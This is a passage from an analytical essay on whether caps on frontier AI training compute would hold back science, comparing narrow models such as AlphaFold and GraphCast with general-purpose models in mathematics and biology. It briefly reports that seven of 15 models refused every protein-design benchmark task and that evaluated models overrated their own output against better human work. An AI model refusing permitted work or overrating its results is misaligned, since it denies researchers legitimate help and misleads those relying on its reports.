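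The list leaves out several things that helped. The problem had a well-defined input and output, since one sequence usually folds into one main shape. Biologists had already collected billions of sequences for other purposes, which gave AlphaFold a second source of evidence. DeepMind knew what it had to achieve because, as Hassabis pointed out, experimenters needed errors below about one ångström. CASP also gave it a blind test that biologists already trusted. Such a contest needs a steady supply of unpublished answers, which is hard to maintain even in this field. CASP now concentrates on problems that deep learning has not solved, and RCSB PDB, the US data centre of the Protein Data Bank, says this makes good targets harder to find.

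Hassabis thinks many problems fit his conditions. He even conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. The conjecture could be true without helping much, because it doesn't specify how many measurements the algorithm would need or who would pay for them.

### Where the structures came from and what they cost

Crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank in 1971 with seven structures. Depositing was voluntary at first, and by the 1980s structural biologists worried that valuable data would be lost. The biochemist Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned to make depositing a condition of publication. An international committee issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually adopted the rule. In 2008 the archive began to require the underlying measurements too, starting with X-ray data, so that its staff could check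 each structure against the evidence. It also converted all its files to a single format.

The archive reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014. Hassabis says it had about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. By March 2026 it had 250,441, according to wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026). Developers in other parts of biology rely on it too. Epoch AI found that 159 of the 1,009 biology models with known training data used it, more than any other dataset.

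RCSB PDB's *Impact* estimates that replacing the archive would cost more than $20 billion, assuming an average of $100,000 for each of its more than 200,000 structures. At that price, the 170,000 structures available for AlphaFold 2 would cost $17 billion. Dubach estimates that the training run cost somewhat less than $1 million, which would make the experiments at least 17,000 times as expensive as the computing.

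The $17 billion figure probably overstates the cost of the data AlphaFold needed, because many entries cover the same proteins. When the academic team that rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold trained it on only about 10,000 protein chains, it came fairly close to the accuracy it reached with the full training set. But determining even 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion, and the team could draw them from an archive that already covered a wide range of proteins.

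Governments, charities and drug companies, not DeepMind, paid for the experiments that produced AlphaFold's training data. They wanted to understand particular proteins, and the archive of results was a by-product. Curating the archive is cheap by comparison, at about $420 for each new structure in the United States. In a field where nobody has run the experiments, or where everyone has kept the results private, someone would have to pay for the data before anyone could train a cheap model on it.

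Here is how four other fields compare:

| Field | What the model predicts | Main data | Cheap second source | How researchers check an answer | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | shape, from sequence | about 170,000 structures in 2020 | billions of sequences | experimental structure | CASP, since 1994 |
| Weather | the atmosphere some hours later | decades of global measurements | physical simulation | the weather that follows | every day |
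| Gene regulation | gene activity, from DNA | large public surveys of cells and tissues | genomes of other species | laboratory measurements | occasional contests |
| Materials | whether a crystal is stable | tens of thousands of known crystals | quantum-mechanical simulation | making the material | no equivalent of CASP |
| Cell responses | gene activity after an intervention | a limited range of genes and cell types | undisturbed cells, of little help so far | disputed | since 2025 |

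### Weather forecasting

Weather meets the conditions at least as well as protein structure does. Forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they have recorded the outcomes for decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) maintains ERA5, a public archive that combines past measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations with a physical simulation to reconstruct the whole atmosphere hour by hour. As with proteins, governments had paid for the measurements for reasons other than training AI.

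DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of this archive. Lam and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physical model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which comes to just under 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or about three times AlphaFold 2's training compute.

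Because GraphCast's training minimises average error, its forecasts tend to blur a storm whose future position is uncertain. DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, avoids this by using diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, to produce many different sharp forecasts. It beat ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

Public weather agencies now run models of this kind every day. ECMWF began running its own in February 2025 and reported that it outperformed physical models by up to 20% on some measures, while using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast. Each forecast uses 0.3% of the computing power of the agency's physical model, but the first version was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones.

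This is good evidence for premise 4, with two qualifications. First, physical forecasts were already good, so these models improved on a working method, while AlphaFold 2 solved structures that earlier methods could not. Second, the new models still depend on physical ones. They are trained on an archive that a physical simulation helped to build, and they normally start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that agencies produce with a physical model.

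### Genomics

Only about 2% of human DNA encodes proteins. The rest contains much of the DNA that affects when and where cells switch genes on, as well as many mutations linked to disease. AlphaGenome, which DeepMind released in June 2025 and described in *Nature* in January 2026, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in liver tissue. A geneticist can run it on two versions of a sequence that differ by one letter and see whether the predictions change. It matched or beat the best other models on nearly all of 26 tests of this kind. DeepMind reported that training one model took four hours and half the compute used to train its predecessor, Enformer.

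Predicting how DNA controls gene activity is a less well defined problem than predicting protein structure. Liver cells and brain cells have nearly the same DNA but use it differently, so the right answer depends on the type of cell. AlphaGenome can only predict for the tissues and measurements in its training data. Public research consortia provided that data, but most of it describes activity along one reference genome, which reveals little about the effects of genetic differences between people. DeepMind says that the model still has trouble with DNA that controls a gene from more than 100,000 letters away, and that the company has not designed or tested the model for predicting a person's traits or health from their genome.

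AlphaGenome shows that a small training budget can be enough for a useful improvement in genomics too. But no result so far justifies calling gene regulation largely solved, which is how Moult described protein structure.

### Materials

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that it rated the most stable. GNoME relied on a simulator based on density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics that chemists use to estimate a crystal's energy. A crystal is stable if no combination of competing compounds has lower energy. GNoME screened candidates, and its developers calculated the energies of the best ones and retrained the model on the results. After several rounds, more than 80% of the candidates selected by one of its search methods were stable according to the calculation.

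The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. DeepMind cited 736 of the structures that other laboratories had made independently, which shows that the stability predictions can be right but doesn't show that the materials are useful.

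A more basic problem is that the calculations assign every atom a fixed place. In real crystals, similar elements often swap places at random, so a "new" ordered compound may actually be a known disordered one. In 2024, critics raised this problem with A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that had reported making 41 predicted compounds in 17 days, and concluded that it had made no new materials. In January 2025, Microsoft published MatterGen, which designs crystals with requested properties, and had a laboratory make one of its designs. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt replied that the result was a disordered compound known since 1972 and already in the training data.

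GNoME therefore nominally met Hassabis's conditions, with an enormous search space, a clear objective and an efficient simulator, but the simulator was not accurate enough about what chemists cared about. A simulator lets developers replace experiments with computing, but the model then learns to reproduce the simulator's results, and someone still has to make the material to check them. DeepMind seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it announced in December 2025 that it would set up an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

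### Virtual cells

Biologists want a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell responds to a drug or a change in its genes. To collect data for one, they raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in many cells and measure how active all the other genes are afterward. The measurement destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after. Several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of mostly undisturbed cells, hoping that the networks would learn enough about how genes work together to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

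Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven neural networks with formulas that they had deliberately made too simple. In one test, experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The rival formula just added up the effects of the two genes:

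*y*(A and B) = *y*(A) + *y*(B) − *y*(neither)

Here *y* is the activity of some other gene on a logarithmic scale. If *y* is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after raising gene A and 6 after raising gene B, the formula predicts 8 for both together. The formula falsely assumes that genes never interact, but every network still had a substantially larger error than the formula did. None of the networks was better at finding interactions than simply assuming that the cell doesn't change at all.

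In a second test, the networks had to predict the effect of altering genes that were never altered in the training data. None consistently beat a formula that always predicts the average of the training experiments. A simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell did best. Data on undisturbed cells helped very little.

This last result suggests that virtual cells lack an equivalent of the protein sequences that helped AlphaFold predict shape. Data on undisturbed cells are also plentiful, but they seem to contain much less evidence of how cells would respond to an intervention.

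*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also found a simple method that beat the best neural networks. Using their benchmark *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported the result stated in its title for four more datasets.

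Some researchers think the problem lies in how predictions are scored. Workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025) describe a reply by Miller and colleagues, who found that neural networks do beat uninformative baselines on measures that clearly separate good predictions from bad ones. *VCBench* (2026) explains how other measures could miss this advantage, since a simple formula can match the overall pattern of gene activity and still be wrong about which genes an intervention affects. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out". Either way, the field lacks one of Hassabis's conditions, because researchers can't agree on what counts as a good prediction.

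The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, started a yearly contest in 2025 to settle such disputes. Teams in the first contest had to predict the effects of lowering the activity of chosen genes in human embryonic stem cells, and more than 300 submitted final entries. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model had a larger average error than a naive baseline. The rules didn't penalise this, so the top teams concentrated on the other two scoring measures, one of which rewarded models for exaggerating the size of their predictions. Arc concluded that models were not yet consistently beating naive baselines, though they had become better at telling interventions apart and at finding the affected genes. The winners, from the company BioMap, combined a neural network with ordinary statistics. Lapierre, a contestant, writes in *The Real Value of the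 Virtual Cell Challenge* that none of the many elaborate neural networks he tried beat his simple regression.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder and more useful task for the second contest. Teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had seen only undisturbed cells, and six measures replaced the original three. Arc said it was aiming for an "AlphaFold and ImageNet moment" but did not expect one that year. (ImageNet is the image collection and contest that made neural networks popular in 2012.) Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won in November and credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of experimental data (Illumina, 2026). Illumina has a commercial interest in persuading biologists to sequence more cells. But DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that all top seven teams drew on real experiments,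 which fits what Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found about the value of data from interventions.

### Whether money can buy the missing data

One view of this record is that few problems have all four of the advantages that protein structure had: a single main answer per sequence, an archive that took 50 years to build, a second source of data and a trusted contest. A model that learns from raw measurements has to find the regularities itself, so it needs either a huge number of measurements or experts who can build the right knowledge into the network. Language models, by contrast, learn from text in which people have already explained much of what they know. Success may be even rarer than the fields above suggest, because researchers presumably tried the most promising ones first.

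The other view is that the data is missing because nobody has paid for it. Biohub (2026) took this position in April when it launched the Virtual Biology Initiative, a five-year programme to collect open data for models of the cell. It argued that the scientific and technical foundations exist but that an accurate model needs "orders of magnitude more data", and it cited the Protein Data Bank as a precedent. In October, Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that the total had reached $1.8 billion:

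| Contributor | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measurement technology and its own data, $100 million for outside research |
| US Department of Energy | more than $500 million over five years | laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
| US National Institutes of Health | more than $500 million | existing datasets from past federal spending |
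| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | technology and datasets |

The government has therefore already spent about $500 million of the total, which leaves roughly $1.3 billion for new work. That is less than a tenth of the cost of replacing the structures available for AlphaFold 2, and less than structural biologists seem to spend in a year. RCSB PDB's *New Features* (2025) reports more than 20,000 new structures in 2025, which would cost $2 billion at $100,000 each. More public money may follow, since the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a wider federal programme for AI in science.

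Cell data is much cheaper per measurement than protein structures, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Biohub. Arc's first contest used about 1,000 cells for each gene it altered. At that depth, altering each of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes one at a time takes 20 million cells per cell type. A billion cells would cover 50 cell types, which seems affordable. But there are about 200 million pairs of genes, and testing them all would take 200 billion cells for one cell type, even without varying the drug, dose or timing. Models would therefore have to generalise from a small sample of combinations, which they have so far done badly.

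Funders also have to decide what to measure. Crystallographers knew they wanted atomic positions, but biologists still disagree about which measurements describe a cell well enough to predict its behaviour. Biohub's large budget for new instruments suggests that it considers existing ones inadequate. Access is also a difficulty, because commercial funders will have the data to themselves for a year before it becomes public, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*. The delay is tolerable, and probably better than going without the companies' money, but it moves away from the Protein Data Bank's model.

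### What this means for a world with caps

If data is the main shortage and money can buy it, a cap on frontier models would do little harm to this kind of science. It would not restrict laboratories, sequencing machines or telescopes, and GraphCast shows that a successful narrow model may need less than 10^22 FLOP. Governments that introduced a cap could offset some of the harm by paying for data. They might have to replace some private money, since Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are providing nearly a quarter of the new funds for the Virtual Biology Initiative, and Google and Meta can afford this partly because investors expect so much from AI. Even a well-funded programme would need years to run its experiments.

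If good problems are rare, premise 4 is false as a general claim. Under a cap, scientists would keep AlphaFold and the weather models and gain more useful tools like AlphaGenome, but many fields would get nothing comparable. The strong conclusion would then depend on whether frontier models could do better in those fields.

General-purpose models might not overcome the shortage of cell data, because they have no more measurements of cells than narrow models have. In the original argument's terms, missing data lowers both *T*, what science would gain from AI without a cap, and *N*, what it would gain with one. A more capable general model could still get around the shortage in ways that a narrow model can't, for example by drawing on the published literature, choosing more informative experiments or helping to run them. Arc already uses AI agents to find and clean public data on single cells.

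The record so far supports a limited version of premise 4. Narrow models can bring large gains where decades of good public data exist and predictions can be checked quickly against reality, as in weather forecasting. Funders could plausibly create these conditions on purpose, but this is untested. Virtual cells will be the first big test, and supporters of caps should want to see the new data produce models that clearly beat simple formulas at predicting the effects of disturbing a cell, in cell types whose responses to disturbance were not in the training data.

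## What general-purpose models contribute to science

In fields that lack the data for another AlphaFold, the strong conclusion depends on premise 5, that general-purpose models contribute little that narrow models cannot. A general-purpose model might still help in such a field by drawing on published research, planning experiments or proving theorems. When Tegmark defended something close to premise 5 in 2024, AlphaFold was the best example of AI in science. General-purpose models have since settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics, which no narrow model had come close to doing. They have achieved less in biology, where most of their laboratory-confirmed results also relied on narrow models.

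### Proofs from general-purpose models

A standard formula, li(*x*), estimates how many prime numbers there are up to *x*. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about a related function, and one consequence is a limit on how far this estimate can be wrong. For every *x* from 2,657 upwards:

error of li(*x*) < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

For the primes up to a trillion, this allows an error of at most 1.1 million. The real error is about 38,000, out of 37.6 billion primes. Computers can confirm the limit for particular numbers, but for 167 years nobody could prove it for all of them.

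On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published it only as computer code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge contributed a good deal himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first had the search explore an easier setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. The work took months, and he says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. OpenAI's models have needed less guidance on other problems. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

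Two of OpenAI's results are comparable in importance to the Riemann proof. On 26 October the company released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

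Narrow systems once led in mathematics. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for the subject, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI solved five of that year's six. Broad training probably helps even more in research than in contests. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

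A large language model trained only on mathematics could be called narrow, but a cap on training compute would still block it, and there is no sign that a small model could do the same work. Premise 5 is therefore false for mathematics, at least in the form that matters for caps.

### How a computer checks a proof

The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

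Lean could still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof, describes four checks:

1. **The statement.** Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already examined.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file.
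3. **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a subtly altered one.
4. **The logic.** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

One of the programs took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the whole proof and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Some mathematicians now wait for such a check before they publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mentions that Tristan Buckmaster, for example, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

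Verifying a proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it does not prove outright. Mathematicians can already use the theorem, but it may take them years to learn what they can from its proof.

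### Why biology is harder to check

Cheap checking makes even an unreliable model useful. Suppose an attempt at a problem costs *a* to generate and *c* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*. Finding a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is:

cost = (*a* + *c*) / *p*

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $1 to generate, checking every attempt by computer for one cent brings the total cost per success to about $1,010. Testing every attempt in a laboratory for $200 brings it to about $201,000. These prices are invented, but laboratory tests do cost much more than computer checks. Automatic checks also help with training, because developers can use them to score millions of practice problems.

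Lean also catches mistakes before anyone builds on them. If a biologist makes a chain of ten inferences that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%, and the biologist may not find a mistake until an experiment fails. The experiment may also be too narrow to settle the main question. For example, a laboratory can confirm within weeks that a protein binds to its target, but not that it will help a patient.

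For these reasons, the mathematical results don't show that general models will soon be as successful in biology. They are better evidence about parts of science where a computer can check the answer, such as algorithms and some theoretical physics.

### Hypotheses from the published literature

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in early 2025, is a group of agents based on the Gemini 2.0 model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes three tests of the system's ideas against laboratory results. In one, existing drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells at doses doctors could plausibly use. In another, drugs against some of the targets it proposed for liver fibrosis reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

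The third test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria inside virus-like shells. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how the DNA does this, and had discovered that the shells pick up tails from different viruses. They gave the co-scientist the question before publishing the answer, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. One of the microbiologists, José Penadés, later told New Scientist that the pieces of the answer had already been published separately and that the system had put them together.

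This is the clearest case in biology of a general model succeeding without a specialized one. A structure predictor could not have done the task, which was to connect findings from many papers. But the microbiologists already had a specific question when they consulted the system, and they knew its answer was right only because of their own experiments. We also can't tell from a few successes how often its highest-ranked ideas are wrong.

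### Agents that run narrow models

In most other biological successes, an agent has planned the work and a narrow model has done the calculations that the agent can't do well. The agent turns a scientist's request into a series of steps, finds relevant papers, writes the input files and runs programs such as AlphaFold. It reads the results and decides what to try next.

The Virtual Lab, a project from Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a search for nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to newer variants of the Covid-19 virus. GPT-4o played a lead scientist, several specialists and a critic, who discussed the project in a series of meetings (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *The virtual lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*).

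The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones. They also chose three tools and wrote much of the code to connect them. A protein language model from the ESM family suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold 2 predicted how each mutant would sit on the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta, a physics-based program, estimated how strongly it would bind. The laboratory tested 92 designs. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form, and two bound better to a newer variant while still binding strongly to the original virus.

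GPT-4o planned the project, which the narrow models could not have done, but it needed them to calculate the structures. A human protein designer could also have planned it, and might well have chosen the same three tools. No human team worked on the same problem for comparison, so the result shows that agents can do the job, but not that they do it better than people. The same applies to the binders that Claude designed with existing protein models in August 2026.

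Agents can also do some things that narrow AI cannot. Teneggi (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, connected a language model to Rosetta. On proteins made of the usual 20 amino acids, the agent matched specialised AI models and human experts. It did about as well with artificial amino acids, where specialised AI models fail. Even with careful prompting, the language model often failed to produce valid Rosetta commands until the developers built an environment to guide it. Much of the success therefore came from ordinary software engineering, which a cap would not affect.

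The range of instructions a narrow model can accept from an agent also matters. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 researched 20 target proteins and wrote 200 binder specifications for each, which several design models then turned into structures. Prompteina, which accepts a wider range of instructions than the other models, scored best. The scores are another program's confidence that the proteins would bind, so they are weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

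### An agent that improved AlphaFold 3's predictions

In *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (November 2026) measured what an agent can add to AlphaFold 3, a narrow model, by changing only the sequence alignments the model receives. To predict how two proteins fit together, AlphaFold's standard software searches for relatives of each protein and pairs those from the same species, because mutations that occur together may show where the proteins touch. Pairing by species makes sense when both proteins come from one organism, but makes little sense for a human receptor and the virus protein that attaches to it.

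For each complex, the agent began with the standard alignment and AlphaFold's prediction from it. It then wrote small programs to analyse the aligned sequences, removed or re-paired some of the sequences, and ran AlphaFold again. It could see AlphaFold's confidence scores but not the true structure. After about seven runs on average, it chose one alignment as its answer.

Zhang and colleagues scored the predictions with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the contact between two proteins matches experiment. Researchers usually call a prediction acceptable from 0.23 and high-quality from 0.80. All the structures were newer than AlphaFold 3's training data:

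| Test set | Contacts between proteins | Standard alignment | Agent's alignment | Proteins from different species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldBench | 278 | 0.584 | 0.604 | 0.465 → 0.612 (19 contacts) |
| FoldBench-v2, hard subset | 299 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.323 → 0.371 (31 contacts) |
| HD439 | 438 | 0.583 | 0.624 | 0.482 → 0.562 (99 contacts) |

The average gain is small, but a few predictions went from useless to very good. One complex joined two human proteins to an artificial protein with no true relatives in nature. The standard alignment had 16,384 rows, most of them covering only the artificial protein, and AlphaFold's prediction scored 0.048. The agent cut the alignment to 425 rows, and the score rose to 0.866.

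The scores in the table are averages over 25 structures per complex. A user who keeps only AlphaFold's top-ranked structure would gain less, between 0.013 and 0.031. The best of the 25 structures hardly improved. AlphaFold could usually find a good structure from the standard alignment, and the agent mainly increased how often it did so.

The agent processed 4.05 billion tokens for 959 complexes, and AlphaFold ran for 826 GPU hours. That is about 4.2 million tokens and 52 GPU minutes per complex. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the language model would cost about $4 per complex. An expert could make the same kind of adjustments, but at two hours per complex would need about a working year for all 959.

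Using the agent still takes a lot of effort for a small average gain. With the same GPU time, a user could generate about 175 structures from the standard alignment instead of 25 and keep the most confident one. More attempts improved antibody predictions in the OpenFold3 team's tests, so this simpler approach might achieve part of the gain without an agent. The agent is more likely to be worth the effort for proteins from different species, where the standard pairing is unreliable.

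Zhang and colleagues also let the agent see its true score, which raised its average gain on FoldBench from 0.020 to 0.059. Without the score, the agent found alignments that would have gained 0.035, but it lost 41% of that by choosing the wrong one at the end. This supports the comparison with mathematics, because the same model with the same tools gained about three times as much when it could check its answers.

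### General models without narrow tools

General-purpose models are much worse at protein tasks when they can't call a specialised model. On Dream-Folding-Bench, the best agent found roughly the right fold when it could search databases, but did little better than chance without them.

*VibeProteinBench* (Seo, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of skills. Models had to answer questions about a protein from its sequence, improve an existing protein, and create a new one from a written description or for a given target. To make memorisation less likely, the questions covered proteins that entered a standard database after 1 September 2025. No model did well at all three tasks, with or without tools. The models were fairly good at recognising a protein's properties, but success rates fell sharply when they had to change or create one. Language models trained specially for science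 didn't do well at all three either. Other programs scored the designs, so laboratory tests might rank the models differently.

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind, which is available only to approved organisations, by training its general model GPT-5.5 further on biology. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) compares the two models on OpenAI's own tests. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% on analysing genetic data. Both models failed about three quarters of the tasks in these two tests. GPT-Rosalind's lead was larger on questions about laboratory procedures, at 63.2% against 55.8%. Most of GPT-Rosalind's ability therefore comes from the general model, so a cap that ruled out GPT-5.5 would also have ruled out GPT-Rosalind.

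IntuitionLabs summarises an experiment by the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics in which GPT-Rosalind made ten attempts at predicting the function of RNA sequences. The best attempt beat more than 95% of expert biologists, but choosing the best of ten overstates the model's ability unless it could identify its best attempt without seeing the answers.

OpenAI also expects GPT-Rosalind to rely on other software. When OpenAI launched the model, it released a plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*.

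General-purpose models are starting to do some of the work of specialised models. Claude Fable 5.2 has learned to predict protein sequences, and GPT-6.2 can design the shapes of binders itself. GPT-6.2's success rate was much lower than Claude's when Claude used specialised models, but the experiments differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. General-purpose models may take over more of this work. That would weaken premise 5 further only if they do it better than specialised models, because a second way to get the same answer adds little to science.

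### Open-ended research and the wait for experiments

Most benchmarks give a model a clear task, but a scientist also has to decide which question is worth asking and which result matters. In October 2026, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested this kind of judgement by giving six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as planning a research project or drafting a short article (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available points (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

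A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and were poor at identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

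These weaknesses matter for the claim that general agents will soon run whole research programmes. An agent that settles for its first idea and overrates its own results needs an outside check, which in biology is usually an experiment. But the weaknesses may not last. If Hong graded both rounds the same way, the top score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month.

Better judgement would not remove the need for laboratory work. The co-scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that microbiologists had taken years to establish. If they had had that hypothesis at the start, they would have skipped some dead ends, but they would still have had to grow the bacteria and test the idea. Most of the binders that GPT-6.2 designed failed in the laboratory, and only the tests showed which ones worked. An agent can save time by choosing better experiments, but the cells still take as long to grow,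 and clinical trials take even longer.

### Which results needed a frontier model

The models behind these results differ widely in age and strength:

| Result | General-purpose model | Its part | Part of narrow models or other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude (2026) | finding and writing the proof, with Alpöge | Lean checked it |
| Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions | internal OpenAI model (2026) | finding the counterexamples | Lean checked the main result |
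| Spread of DNA between bacteria | Gemini 2.0 (2024) | proposing the explanation | none needed |
| Virtual Lab nanobodies | GPT-4o (2024) | planning and coding | mutations, structures and binding estimates |
| Binders to 15 targets | Claude (2026) | running the project from human instructions | designing and scoring proteins |
| Better alignments for AlphaFold 3 | GLM-5.3 (2026) | choosing and pairing sequences | AlphaFold 3 predicted the structures |

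In mathematics, the new proofs depended on the strongest models. Language models from 2024 could not have produced them, even with good tools, and for the Poincaré conjecture OpenAI used a model that it had not yet released. If governments had frozen training compute at the level of GPT-4 in 2023, mathematicians would probably not have these theorems now. They might still have proved some of them later, because developers also improve models without using more compute.

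Older or weaker models have been enough for much of the work in biology. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, planned the Virtual Lab project, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is not among the strongest models of 2026. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan et al., 2026) tested how well 15 general-purpose models use protein design tools. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, shared the top scores with Gemini 3 Pro, which shows that using the tools well doesn't require the latest model. Newer models may still be better, because seven of the 15 refused every task, presumably to prevent misuse, and some of those may be more capable.

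A cap at today's level would therefore preserve nearly everything that general-purpose models have so far done for biologists. A cap that allowed only models no larger than AlphaFold would remove every general-purpose model in the table. Biologists could still run the narrow models themselves, as they did before agents existed, but more slowly and on fewer proteins.

Cheaper models might also catch up with frontier models under a cap. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best model with downloadable weights performs about as well as the best closed model did six or seven months earlier. If science follows the same pattern, work that needs a frontier model today could soon be possible with a cheaper one. But developers of cheaper models often build on frontier progress, for example by training on the output of stronger models, so they might catch up more slowly if frontier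 models stopped improving.

The larger uncertainty is what models more capable than today's would add. In mathematics, recent progress suggests that a cap on scaling would hold the field back a great deal. In biology, a stronger model would probably plan better and make fewer mistakes, but the evidence so far indicates that better data and faster experiments would help at least as much.

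## Which scientific models proposed compute caps would allow

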